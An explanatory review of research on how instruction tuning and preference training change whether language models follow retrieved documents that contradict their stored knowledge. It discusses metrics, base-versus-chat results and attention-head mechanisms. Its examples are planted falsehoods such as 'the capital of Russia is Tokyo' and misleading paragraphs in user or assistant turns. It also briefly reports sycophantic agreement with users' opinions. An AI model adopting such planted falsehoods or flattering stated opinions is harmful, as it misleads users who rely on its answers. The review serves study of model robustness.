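# How instruction tuning and preference training change whether language models follow retrieved documents

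## What it means for a model to follow a document

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. They then train it on instructions and people's preferences until it behaves as a chat assistant. Many products built on such assistants also fetch documents and place them in the prompt before the model answers. The model can then draw on both the documents and what it learned in the first round of training, and the two sometimes disagree. This report is about how the second round of training affects whether the model follows the documents when they do.

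### Retrieval, stored knowledge and conflict

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual name for answering from retrieved documents. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) describes its two steps. A retriever, such as a search engine, selects a small set of passages from a large collection, and a language model then answers the question with those passages, called the context, in its prompt. RAG lets a model use facts that are newer than its training data, or too obscure for it to have learned, without retraining.

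Stored knowledge is what the model can use to answer questions without a document. Papers call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context supports one answer and stored knowledge supports another.

Two conflicts will serve as examples throughout. In the first, from *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) put a false sentence in the prompt, saying that the capital of Russia is Tokyo, while the model's stored answer is Moscow. A longer version adds that an official Russian government website lists Tokyo as the capital and that the city has the royal palace. The second comes from *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025). A passage correctly reports that Matt Garman has been chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, since June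 2024, while the model's stored answer is the outdated Andy Jassy. Liu and Roth name updated information as a common cause of such conflicts.

Retrieved passages can be false even when no attacker wrote them. Liu and colleagues ran factual questions with a single correct answer through Google and had annotators read up to ten results for each. For about 25% of the questions, the results supported more than one answer, so at least one result was wrong or misleading.

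Researchers disagree about whether models usually rely on their memory or on the documents they are given. Liu and Roth cite some studies in which models relied too heavily on memory, others in which models grounded their answers in the documents, and one that found both, depending on whether the model saw a single coherent passage or evidence on each side. The tested models also differed in how their developers had trained them. That is one possible explanation for the conflicting results, and the reason to examine training.

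### From base model to chat model

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or continue in some other way that would look plausible on a web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more story assignments.

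Supervised instruction tuning (SFT) comes next. People write instructions with good responses, and training makes those responses more likely, token by token. For InstructGPT, the chat model that Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, this stage used about 13,000 prompts. From this stage on, developers usually wrap each prompt in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) link the template to a loss in models' use of supplied text, so the template itself may matter.

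Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score r. The scores translate into a probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting far from the SFT version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, raising the probability of the chosen one relative to the other. With both methods, what the model learns about documents depends on the comparisons. If the preferred response repeats the passage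 and the rejected one corrects it, the model learns to repeat passages, and it learns to correct them if the labels are reversed.

Some developers add a last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answer, for instance to a mathematics problem. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on where it came from.

Most model releases contain only the base model and the finished chat model, so comparing them shows only the combined effect of all the training in between. OLMo 3, a family of open models, also includes checkpoints (saved versions) from intermediate stages. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of how well models explain their own behaviour, lists the checkpoints in order: pretraining, a "midtraining" phase on higher-quality data, the base model after additional training on long texts, SFT, DPO, and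 RLVR. Researchers can present the same conflict to the model at each stage and see where its answer changes.

### Measuring which source wins

The basic measure is the context reliance rate. Pandere and colleagues define it as the fraction of conflict prompts on which the model follows the injected context instead of its memory:

context reliance rate = N(context) / N(conflict)

N(context) is the number of conflict prompts on which the model gives the context's answer, and N(conflict) is the total number of conflict prompts. Neither count includes prompts without a conflict, because the two sources give the same answer on those prompts and the output does not show which one the model used.

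The denominator of the context reliance rate has three parts: N(conflict) = N(context) + N(stored) + N(neither). The last part counts refusals, evasions and answers that match no source. If a model gives the context's answer on 30 of 100 conflict prompts, the stored answer on 50 and something else on 20, its context reliance rate is 0.30. Dropping the "neither" group would raise the rate to 30/80, or 0.375. Tuning can also lower the rate without moving the model towards stored knowledge, by turning some context answers into refusals. This happens in practice on a small scale. With one-sentence falsehoods, the base version of Gemma-3-4B had no answers in the "neither" group, while its chat version had 48 out of 870, about 5.5%.

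*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) avoids part of this difficulty by reporting two numbers. Counterfactual accuracy is the share of outputs that contain the context's answer, and parametric accuracy is the share that contain the answer from pretraining. The two need not add up to one, because an output such as "the passage gives Tokyo, but the capital is Moscow" contains both answers.

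A false passage can conflict with a model's stored answer only if the model has learned one. Pandere and colleagues treat the true answer in their dataset as the memory answer, but their filter tests whether each answer fits in a single token, not whether each model has learned it. Every model of this size will have learned Moscow, but a small model may not have learned the answer to another of their prompts, that Wesco International has its headquarters in Pittsburgh. A safer procedure, which the survey literature credits to Xie and colleagues, is to ask the model the question without a document first, then write a passage that contradicts its reply.

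Researchers score answers in two main ways. The first is to let the model write and search its text for either answer. Pandere and colleagues let it write up to ten tokens and look for the false answer or any accepted form of the true one. This measures what a user would see, but it is sensitive to style, since a chat model that opens with a polite half-sentence could run out of tokens before it gives its answer. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) has a related problem with questions over knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Its prompts allowing or forbidding stored knowledge produced responses in different formats, and a scorer that handles one format better than the other cannot isolate the effect of the instruction. Base and chat models also differ in format, so the same problem could affect comparisons between them.

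The other way does not let the model write. The researcher appends each candidate answer to the prompt and reads off the probability that the model assigns to it, averaged over the answer's n tokens so that long answers do not lose merely for being long:

score(a) = (1/n) · [log p(a₁ | prompt) + log p(a₂ | prompt, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | prompt, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)]

The model counts as following the context if score(Tokyo) exceeds score(Moscow). The format of its answer no longer matters, and the "neither" group disappears, since one of the two must score higher. However, a model that would have refused or asked for a better source is still classified as following the context or not. Pandere and colleagues ran both methods, and the results agreed within 2.6 percentage points in every comparison. This is reassuring for short factual answers like the ones they used, but less relevant to summaries or long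 replies, which have no short list of candidates to score.

### When following the document is the right answer

A high context reliance rate can be good or bad. For someone who wants to know a fact about the world, that depends on whether the document or the model's memory is right.

| | Stored knowledge right | Stored knowledge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Document true** | No conflict. The passage gives Moscow and so do the weights. | Conflict. The passage names Garman, the weights give Jassy. Follow the document. |
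| **Document false** | Conflict. The passage gives Tokyo, the weights give Moscow. Keep the stored answer. | Neither source helps. An old passage names Jassy and so do the weights, or the passage names some third person. Find another source or admit doubt. |

Following the document is correct in the Garman cell and an error in the Tokyo cell. A model that always follows the context scores 1.0 in both, and a model that ignores every document scores 0 in both. A user would want a model that scores high in the Garman cell and low in the Tokyo cell. So context faithfulness (answering or reporting according to the supplied text, whether or not it is true) and resistance to falsehood (not adopting a false claim when the model's stored knowledge is right) are separate quantities that researchers have to measure on separate prompts.

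A little arithmetic shows how much the mix of cases matters. Let q be the share of conflicts in which the document is true and the weights are wrong, and let the rest be the reverse. Let U be the rate at which the model follows true documents and R the rate at which it keeps its right answer against false ones. Its accuracy on conflicts is

A = q·U + (1 − q)·R

If tuning makes the model less deferential to all documents, so that U falls by d and R rises by d, accuracy changes by (1 − 2q)·d. With d = 0.2, accuracy falls by 16 points on a well-kept document collection where q = 0.9, and rises by 16 points on a collection full of planted falsehoods where q = 0.1. A change improves accuracy on every collection only if it raises U or R without lowering the other. To achieve that, the model has to use some clue about which documents to believe, such as their date, source or evidence.

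Experiments mostly test false passages because they are easy to make by swapping a name, whereas a true update requires a fact that changed after the model's training data ended. Readers who see that tuning "lowers context reliance" should therefore check whether the documents were true.

### Three tasks that use the same passage

The table applies when the user wants the truth about the world. Users also make other requests about the same passage, and the right output depends on the request.

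In the first task, the model answers a question about the world and treats the passage only as evidence. The correct answer to "What is the capital of Russia?" is Moscow, even if the passage names another city.

The user may instead tell the model to answer only from the document. Then the answer is Tokyo, and if the document has no answer, the model should report that it found none. A firm that runs an assistant over its own contracts or internal rules wants this behaviour, because a plausible answer from general knowledge could be wrong for that firm.

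Reporting what a document says is a separate task. If a passage says that the capital of Russia is Tokyo, a summary should report that claim and attribute it to the passage. The summary is then true, because it describes the passage and asserts nothing about Russia, and the model can add that the claim is mistaken and remain faithful. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) study this task in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, and they count a report followed by a separate, explicit disclaimer as faithful. They count changes to the content as failures, such as weakening "confirmed" to "claims" or giving the opposite of the source without notice. They exclude requests for advice, such as whether to drink bleach, because they think a model should intervene in those cases.

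Their measure for this task is the FaithGap. They write each document in two versions that differ only in the central claim, one that agrees with what the model holds to be true and one that contradicts it, and compute

FaithGap = faithful-report rate on agreeing sources − faithful-report rate on disagreeing sources

A gap of zero means that agreement makes no difference, but the reports can still be bad. A model that garbles every document equally also has a gap of zero, so readers need both rates as well as the difference.

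Studies do not always make clear which task they set. The short prompts of Pandere and colleagues give a sentence about Tokyo, then repeat its opening words for the model to finish, with no question or instruction. A base model is trained only to continue text, so repeating "Tokyo" is a sound prediction. Calling it an error assumes the model was asked for the correct answer. Instructions can also change how useful documents appear to be. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction* reports a large benefit from supplied facts where earlier work on clinical questions would have predicted a small one. It attributes part of the gap to the baseline without supplied facts, in which the clinical study let the model use stored knowledge and the newer study forbade it.

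### Why tuning might raise deference, and why it might lower it

Instruction tuning might be expected to make models defer more to supplied documents. Users give a model an itinerary and ask for the total price of the trip, or a table of scores and ask for a ranking. A good response has to come from the supplied text, so training on good responses should teach the model to rely on it. Goyal and colleagues set out this expectation before testing it.

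In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers check responses on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summaries and questions about a supplied text, where the output should contain nothing that is absent from the input. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases, and InstructGPT, which was tuned from GPT-3, did so in 21%. Tuning can therefore make a model keep closer to its input. But the prompts were ordinary ones from customers, not selected to contradict what GPT-3 had learned, so the result doesn't show what happens when the input is false. Another of their prompts did contain a false premise. It asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few of their training prompts contained false premises, and expected that adding such prompts would help.

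Training a model to reject false premises teaches it to overrule text in its prompt, which is a reason to expect it to follow documents less. OpenAI's instructions to labellers for the final evaluation of InstructGPT list two requirements under truthfulness. A summary should use only information from the input, and a response to a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail should refute the premise. During training, labellers had put helpfulness first, and a helpful response to a passage about Tokyo could reasonably either follow the passage or correct it.

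Instruction data also contain a lot of plain recall. Among the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model, 12.4% were open questions, which come without a text to answer from, while 2.6% were closed questions and 4.2% were summaries. According to Goyal and colleagues, about 30% of the examples in Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset, include any input text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), the earlier version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, scored examples in three instruction datasets by how much the response depends on the supplied text, and found that context-dependent examples were rare in all three. It hypothesizes that models learn from such data to give the user's text less weight. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, also starts from the fact that instruction datasets mix examples with and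 without supporting text. Whether instruction tuning makes models give the text more or less weight may therefore depend on the mixture.

Zahraei and colleagues propose that preference training also makes models less faithful to documents. They suggest that comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness rate a faithful summary of a false or offensive source as the worse response, and that the model then becomes less faithful to other sources that conflict with its training.

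Some evidence favours the second expectation. The chat models that Pandere and colleagues tested rejected one-sentence falsehoods far more often than their base versions did. The researchers point out that the same tendency would be a problem when a correct update arrives in one sentence. Their prompts contained only false statements, though, so we can only infer from the Tokyo cell of the table how the chat models would treat a one-line notice of Garman's appointment.

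## Base and chat versions shown the same false statement

The most direct way to see what the second round of training does is to give the same prompt, containing a false statement, to a base model and to the chat model its developer made from it, then compare their answers. Both models have the same architecture, token vocabulary and pretraining, so none of these can explain a difference between their answers.

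That control matters because models differ widely in what they know. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models on short factual prompts that contained no false statement. Among the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, the 0.6-billion-parameter model completed 28% of the prompts correctly and the 14-billion-parameter model completed 64%. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the set. If such a model were compared with a large chat model, its lack of knowledge would be mistaken for a tendency to follow the false statement.

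Comparing a base model with its chat version shows only the combined effect of the training stages. If SFT raised the context reliance rate by 20 points and preference training lowered it by 30, the comparison would show only a 10-point fall.

The format of the prompt also complicates the comparison. Chat models are trained to use a chat template, and base models have usually had little or no training on one. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a study of features inside language models, gave chat-formatted prompts to the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the model produced gibberish. Researchers can give both versions plain text, but the chat version doesn't normally receive prompts in that form. They can instead use the template for the chat version only, but then a difference between the two could come from the format or the training.

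### One false sentence and one false passage

Pandere and colleagues gave plain text to the base and chat versions of three models: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The facts come from ParaConflict, a dataset introduced in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025). The researchers kept only facts whose true and false answers are each a single token, because their analysis of the models' internals requires it. This left 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma.

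Each falsehood came in two forms, like the one about Tokyo: a single sentence, whose opening words the model then has to finish, and a longer passage with apparent evidence. The context reliance rates were:

| Pair | One sentence, base | One sentence, chat | Passage, base | Passage, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
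| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

Of 870 prompts, the base Gemma model gave the false answer on 757 (0.870) and the true answer on the other 113. The chat model gave the false answer on 321 (0.369), the true answer on 501, and neither on 48. Tuning removed 436 false answers, most of which became true answers rather than refusals or evasions. With the passage, the base model followed the falsehood on 867 prompts and the chat model on 863.

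Pandere and colleagues interpret this as scepticism towards short, unsupported contradictions, which disappears when the falsehood comes with apparent evidence. The results fit that interpretation, but the two forms also differ in other ways. The passage repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with a question and the start of an answer, while the one-sentence prompt begins the sentence again.

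Repetition alone can have a large effect. Fouilhé and colleagues gave the Pythia base models a false sentence about a country's capital, either once or twice in the prompt. Pythia-2.8B preferred the false capital on 29% of prompts after one copy. After two copies, every Pythia model preferred it on 85% to 97%. Pandere and colleagues did not test repeating the false sentence without the supporting detail, so it is unclear from their results how much of the passage's effect comes from its content.

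A base model that appears to follow a false statement may also just be copying from it. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the false sentence to a true denial, such as "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model still preferred London-type answers on 97% of prompts. The 12-billion-parameter model did so on 9%, down from 51% without the "not". The smallest model was evidently responding to the city's name rather than the claim. Some of the gap between base and chat models on one-sentence prompts could therefore come from the chat model's weaker tendency to copy, rather than a better ability to judge whether the claim is true.

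The passage is closer to a retrieved document than the single sentence is, because retrieval usually returns several sentences with names and details, and a question comes with them. The single sentence resembles a fact from a knowledge graph or a short line that an attacker has planted. Someone building a RAG system should therefore give more weight to the last two columns of the table, where the chat models followed the falsehood on 88% to 99% of prompts. But every sentence in the passages supports the falsehood, whereas a real page with one wrong date would mostly contain true statements, some of which might reveal the error.

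The facts also cover a narrow range of topics. Athletes and their sports make up 532 of the prompts, about 70% of the set for Llama and Qwen and 61% for Gemma. World capitals make up 20 and 50 prompts, respectively. The single-token rule removed every question about a book's author or a company's founder, since people's names almost always take several tokens. The results therefore apply better to short answers from a small set of possibilities than to the names, dates and figures that people look up in documents.

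### Newer and larger pairs

Fouilhé and colleagues used the same dataset without the single-token rule, so all 2,146 facts remained. They tested Qwen3 pairs at five sizes, and Ministral-3, from the French company Mistral, at three. They also used plain text for both versions, on the ground that a template for one side only would confuse the effect of tuning with that of the prompt. These are the shares of prompts on which each model gave the false answer from the context:

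| Pair | One sentence, base | One sentence, chat | Passage, base | Passage, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
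| Ministral-3-14B | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

Ministral followed the false sentence less often after tuning, as the three small pairs did. Qwen3 followed it more often after tuning at every size except the smallest, and at 8 billion parameters the chat version followed it almost twice as often as the base version. So the fall in reliance that Pandere and colleagues found in all three families they tested is not a general result of tuning. The developer's training recipe, or something else that differs between families, can reverse it.

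The Ministral results also qualify the finding about passages. The chat versions followed the false passage on about three quarters of prompts, against 97% for the base versions, so some tuned models resist a well-written falsehood part of the time. The published rates for passages do not divide the other quarter between true answers and answers that match neither source, so it is less clear how well these models resist it. The division can matter because, on one-sentence prompts, the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B gave fewer false answers than its base version but also fewer stored ones, so more of its replies matched neither.

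Mistral also released a "reasoning" version at each size, trained further to work through problems before answering. These versions followed the false passage on 97% of prompts, like the base models. But Fouilhé and colleagues acknowledge that the test allowed only ten tokens per answer, which leaves no room for reasoning.

Averages hide large differences between kinds of fact. On book authors, tuning lowered the share of stored answers by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in Ministral-3-8B. The effect of tuning showed no clear trend with model size in either family, which gives some reason to doubt that the results for 3-billion-parameter models would simply grow or shrink with scale. However, the largest pair here has 14 billion parameters, and Alibaba released its 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model without a base version.

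Qwen-2.5-3B became much less reliant on the prompt after tuning, while most of the Qwen3 models became more reliant. The training and the sets of facts both differed between the two generations, which may explain the difference. Wording may matter as well. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence fixed and changed only the words after it. The chat version of Qwen3-14B gave the capital it had learned in training on 0.0% of prompts when a question followed ("What is the capital of…?"), on 71.0% when the prompt began the sentence again ("The capital of … is"), and on 95.0% when "Of course" was added before that second beginning.

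The one-sentence prompts of Pandere and colleagues end by beginning the sentence again, and this ending made Qwen3-14B much more likely to keep its stored answer. The base version of that model was also sensitive to wording, with a gap of 71.5 points between its highest and lowest rates. Fouilhé and colleagues report only the size of this gap for most models, not the rate for each wording, so tuning could still raise reliance in the same Qwen3 pair with one ending and lower it with another. A rate measured with one prompt format may not hold for the same model with a different format.

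Text between the false statement and the question also affects how much models rely on the statement. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells there raised Pythia-2.8B's reliance from 29% to 93%, but lowered reliance in several Qwen3 and Ministral models by as much as 38.8 points. RAG prompts nearly always contain such unrelated text because retrieved pages cover more than the one fact in question.

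### Whether tuning changes which attention heads matter

To find out how tuning produces the change, Pandere and colleagues also analysed the models' attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A model of this size has hundreds of heads, but earlier researchers had found that a small number in the later layers largely decide conflicts like these. Context heads push the model towards the answer in the prompt, and memory heads push it towards the stored answer, though many heads do some of both. Tuning could change the outcome by giving the same heads more or less weight, which Pandere and colleagues call gating, or by making different heads important, which they call rewiring.

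They began by scoring the heads. Before a model picks its next token, it assigns every candidate a raw score, the logit. The contest between the two answers is then a single number:

L = logit(false answer from the context) − logit(true answer from memory)

They scored each head by how much L changes when the head's output changes slightly. A large score means that a small change moves the model a long way towards one of the answers. For comparison, they used a copy of each prompt with the true answer in place of the false one ("Moscow" for "Tokyo"). The single-token rule keeps both versions the same length, so they can be compared position by position.

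Next, they listed the ten highest-scoring heads in the base model and in the chat model and measured how far the lists overlap:

J = number of heads on both lists / number of heads on at least one list

If two lists of ten share eight heads, J is 8/12, or 0.67, and if they share nine, it is 9/11, or 0.82. Two random lists of ten would rarely share more than one head. Pandere and colleagues decided beforehand that an overlap above 0.6 would count as the same heads and one below 0.3 as different heads. Averaged over the lists of context heads and memory heads, the overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma. Qwen's average is at the 0.6 threshold, with an overlap of 0.67 for context heads and 0.54 for memory heads.

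Pandere and colleagues also compared the 50 most important connections between components in each version. The overlap was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen, but these figures depend on how many connections are included. Qwen's overlap is 0.67 for the top ten connections and 0.35 for the top thousand. They classify Llama as a clear case of gating, and Qwen and Gemma as gating with some doubt about the connections.

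Scores of this kind show which heads are associated with an answer, so the last step was to test whether those heads cause it. The researchers replaced the output of each of the five strongest context heads with its average, so that the heads no longer responded to the particular prompt, and measured the context reliance rate again. The rate fell by 0.83 in the base version of Gemma, from 0.870 to about 0.04. It fell by 0.41 in the base version of Qwen and by 0.31 in the base version of Llama. Doing the same to five random heads from the later layers changed the rate by at most 0.03 on average. The selected heads therefore cause the base models to follow the false sentence.

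The rate fell less in the chat versions, by 0.34 for Gemma, 0.12 for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama. Pandere and colleagues attribute this to the chat versions' lower starting rates, and the proportions support them. The five heads account for about 95% of the base rate and 92% of the chat rate in Gemma, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 46% and 38% in Llama, so in proportion they matter almost as much after tuning as before.

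They conclude from this that tuning reweights existing heads and doesn't build a new mechanism. They expect methods for steering a base model through its heads to work on the chat version too.

There is good evidence that both versions use mostly the same heads, but weaker evidence that reweighting those heads lowered reliance. One could test this by copying the heads' outputs from the chat version into the base version and checking whether Llama's rate drops from 0.675 towards 0.263. Pandere and colleagues leave such swaps between models to future work.

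Their measure of each head's role doesn't show what caused the change either. It runs from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head, and tuning moved its average by −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma. Qwen's heads moved very slightly towards the context, while the model's reliance on the context fell by 42.5 points. Because the measure is a ratio, it could miss a head that became weaker overall but kept the same balance. In that case, the reweighting has not been measured, and the change could also come from heads outside the top ten or from other parts of the network.

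Two other studies used larger models. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained chat models to obey an explicit instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. If the context said "Paris is in England", for example, a model asked where Paris is should answer France under the first instruction and England under the second. The trained models got 85% to 95% right. In a single layer of each model, the researchers then found one direction in the internal activations whose value determined which source the model used. Changing that value also switched the source in the ordinary chat and base versions of Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral, at 7 to 9 billion parameters. Base and chat models therefore seem to use the same direction to choose between context and memory. Tuning might change its usual value, but the experiment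 was not designed to measure that.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that contain somebody's opinion. The wording was the same for both, but the chat version received it in its chat template and the base version as plain text. The heads that retrieve the answer had nearly the same effect in both versions. The ten strongest heads that carry the stated opinion had an average effect of 0.116 in the chat version and 0.051 in the base version. Here, too, tuning seems to have strengthened existing components, but in favor of the prompt. So even if tuning works by reweighting existing components, we can't infer from that alone whether a tuned model will give more weight to the text in its prompt. That may depend on whether the text is a person's opinion or a bare statement about the world.

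### Real passages with the answer replaced

An earlier comparison was closer to ordinary retrieval, and its results pointed in the opposite direction. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, took questions with real supporting passages and replaced every occurrence of the answer with another of the same type. One altered passage credits the 1963 hit "It's My Party" to Mariah Carey instead of Lesley Gore. They tested Llama-2-7B, its chat version, and Vicuna-7B, a model fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B on conversations with ChatGPT. The results here are for the models before the reinforcement learning that is the paper's main subject.

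The researchers used two styles of prompt. The instruction style tells the model to answer the question based on the given context. The opinion style presents the passage as something Bob said and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion. They report how often the model's reply contained the replaced answer, and a memorization ratio, which is the share of stored answers among the replies that gave either one:

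| Model | Prompt | Replaced answer | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (base) | Instruction | 10.2% | 83.4% |
| Llama-2-7B (base) | Opinion | 20.3% | 67.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Instruction | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Opinion | 62.2% | 24.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | Instruction | 48.8% | 39.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | Opinion | 50.8% | 31.3% |

With the instruction prompt, both tuned models followed the altered passage more than four times as often as the base model. We can also calculate from the ratio that the base model gave its stored answer on about 51% of questions and neither answer on nearly 40%, while the chat model gave its stored answer on about 30%. The base model's low rate of following the passage is therefore partly due to its failure to give a usable answer.

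Vicuna was tuned on conversations, without human preference comparisons. With the instruction prompt, it followed the passage as often as Llama-2-7B-chat, which had preference training as well as supervised tuning. Supervised tuning on conversations can therefore produce an increase of this size by itself. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training, because the two models were also tuned on different conversations.

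The task plausibly explains the difference from Pandere and colleagues. The instruction prompt asks for the answer in the passage, and a model trained to follow instructions should give it. The unfinished sentence about Tokyo contains no such request. The opinion style goes further than the instruction prompt by asking only for what Bob said, and the chat model's rate rose by 16 points with it.

The comparison has weaknesses. The three models faced different sets of questions, because Zhang and colleagues kept only those that each model could answer correctly without a passage. The result also depends on the answer format. The large gap in the table appears when the models write their answers freely, but when the researchers made the task multiple-choice, the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B each gave about the same probability to the replaced answer as to the original one, with both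 styles of prompt.

They also tested coherent passages that GPT-4 had written to support false answers, taken from a dataset called ConflictQA. On one set of multiple-choice questions with the instruction prompt, the base model chose the passage's answer 71.4% of the time and the chat model 74.1%. This small gap is consistent with the finding that coherent passages persuade base and chat models about equally. The gap was wider on a second set, which requires several steps of reasoning, where the base model chose the passage's answer 60.0% of the time and the chat model 73.5%.

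### False paragraphs in the user's turn and the assistant's turn

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, tested whether it matters which part of the chat template contains a falsehood, the user's or the assistant's. They used four pairs of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each multiple-choice question came with a false paragraph arguing for one of the wrong options. Their measure divides the number of questions on which the model switched to that option by the number it had answered correctly without the paragraph:

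misinformation susceptibility rate = N(right without the paragraph, misled with it) / N(right without the paragraph)

The measure therefore leaves out questions that the model could not answer anyway.

Han and colleagues placed the paragraph in the same user turn as the question, in a user turn of its own, or in an earlier assistant turn, as though the model had written it. All four base models were most susceptible when the paragraph appeared in the assistant's turn. Three of the four chat models were most susceptible when it had its own user turn, and Qwen2.5 was the exception. They conclude that instruction tuning shifts susceptibility from the assistant's text to the user's text. The chat models were also misled more when the paragraph had its own user turn than when it shared one with the question, typically by 5 to 8 points and by an average of 22 points for Mistral.

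These rankings compare positions within one model. A chat model can be most susceptible to the user's turn and still be harder to mislead there than its base version was, so a change in ranking does not prove that tuning made the model easier to mislead overall. Han and colleagues suggest that base models already distinguish the two roles. But a base model mainly continues text, so its next reply would naturally agree with a paragraph in the assistant's turn. If the role markers confuse some base models as badly as they did the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, part of the contrast could also come from the format.

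When Han and colleagues added a second and a third false paragraph for each question, the gap between how misleading the text was in the user's turn and in the assistant's turn shrank in most of the chat models. In some, the text became more misleading in the assistant's turn. They offer no explanation for this. RAG systems often supply several paragraphs at once, so results from short falsehoods in the user's turn may overstate how much position matters for them. Adding a warning about misinformation to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, made no significant difference to the four open chat models. How the template affects answers from ordinary retrieved documents is a separate question.

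### External hints about confidence

The text in the prompt can also contradict the model's view of its own answer. Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, gave the base and chat versions of Llama-3.2-3B 500 grade-school mathematics problems from a test set called GSM8K. After the model answered a problem, the prompt supplied an outside estimate of confidence, which could be low (25%), medium or high (95%), and asked the model how confident it was. The experiment used four ways of asking. For hints below 50%, the average confidence that each model reported was:

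| Way of asking | Base (hint about 27%) | Chat (hint about 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Command to report the hint | 27% | 25% |
| Explain the hint, then report | 27% | 42% |
| Choose the lower value | 90% | 25% |
| "How confident are you?" | not in the table | 65% |

Both the base and chat versions reported the hint when told to. In ordinary conversation, the chat model reported 65%, 40 points above the hint. The correlation between the hint and the reply was 0.036, so the hint had almost no influence. Cataneo attributes this to RLHF, arguing that training for fluent and confident conversation leads the model to disregard outside corrections.

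The table doesn't establish that. Comparing a base model with its chat version cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the supervised tuning before it. More seriously, the argument depends on comparing the two models on the conversational question, and the table has no base row for it. A figure in the paper reportedly shows that the base model still complied, but the paper gives no number for this. Where the table allows a comparison, the results are mixed. The chat model was worse at explaining the hint and then reporting it, but far better at choosing the lower value, where the base model reported 90%.

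The four ways of asking also set different tasks. A model can obey a command to report a given number by copying it. When asked "How confident are you?", it has to give its own estimate, and the hint is only evidence. That evidence is of doubtful value, because the procedure seems to have attached a low, a medium and a high hint to every problem, whether or not the answer was right. Giving such hints little weight would not be a mistake. A better test would use hints from a checker that is usually right and measure whether they made the model's confidence more accurate.

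## Base and chat versions answering from ordinary documents

Most documents that a retriever returns are not planted falsehoods, but the answer may be surrounded by unrelated sentences or missing entirely. To use these documents well, a model has to find the answer when it is there and notice when it is missing. Two studies compared base and chat models on such tasks, and in both the chat models' results depended heavily on the prompt format.

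### Wikipedia passages and short factual questions

*A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B. The researchers used 2,889 questions from Natural Questions and 11,313 from TriviaQA, two public sets of factual questions with short answers. For each question, a retriever picked the 100-word passages most similar to it from a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia. The prompt contained one to ten of these passages, which the researchers call documents.

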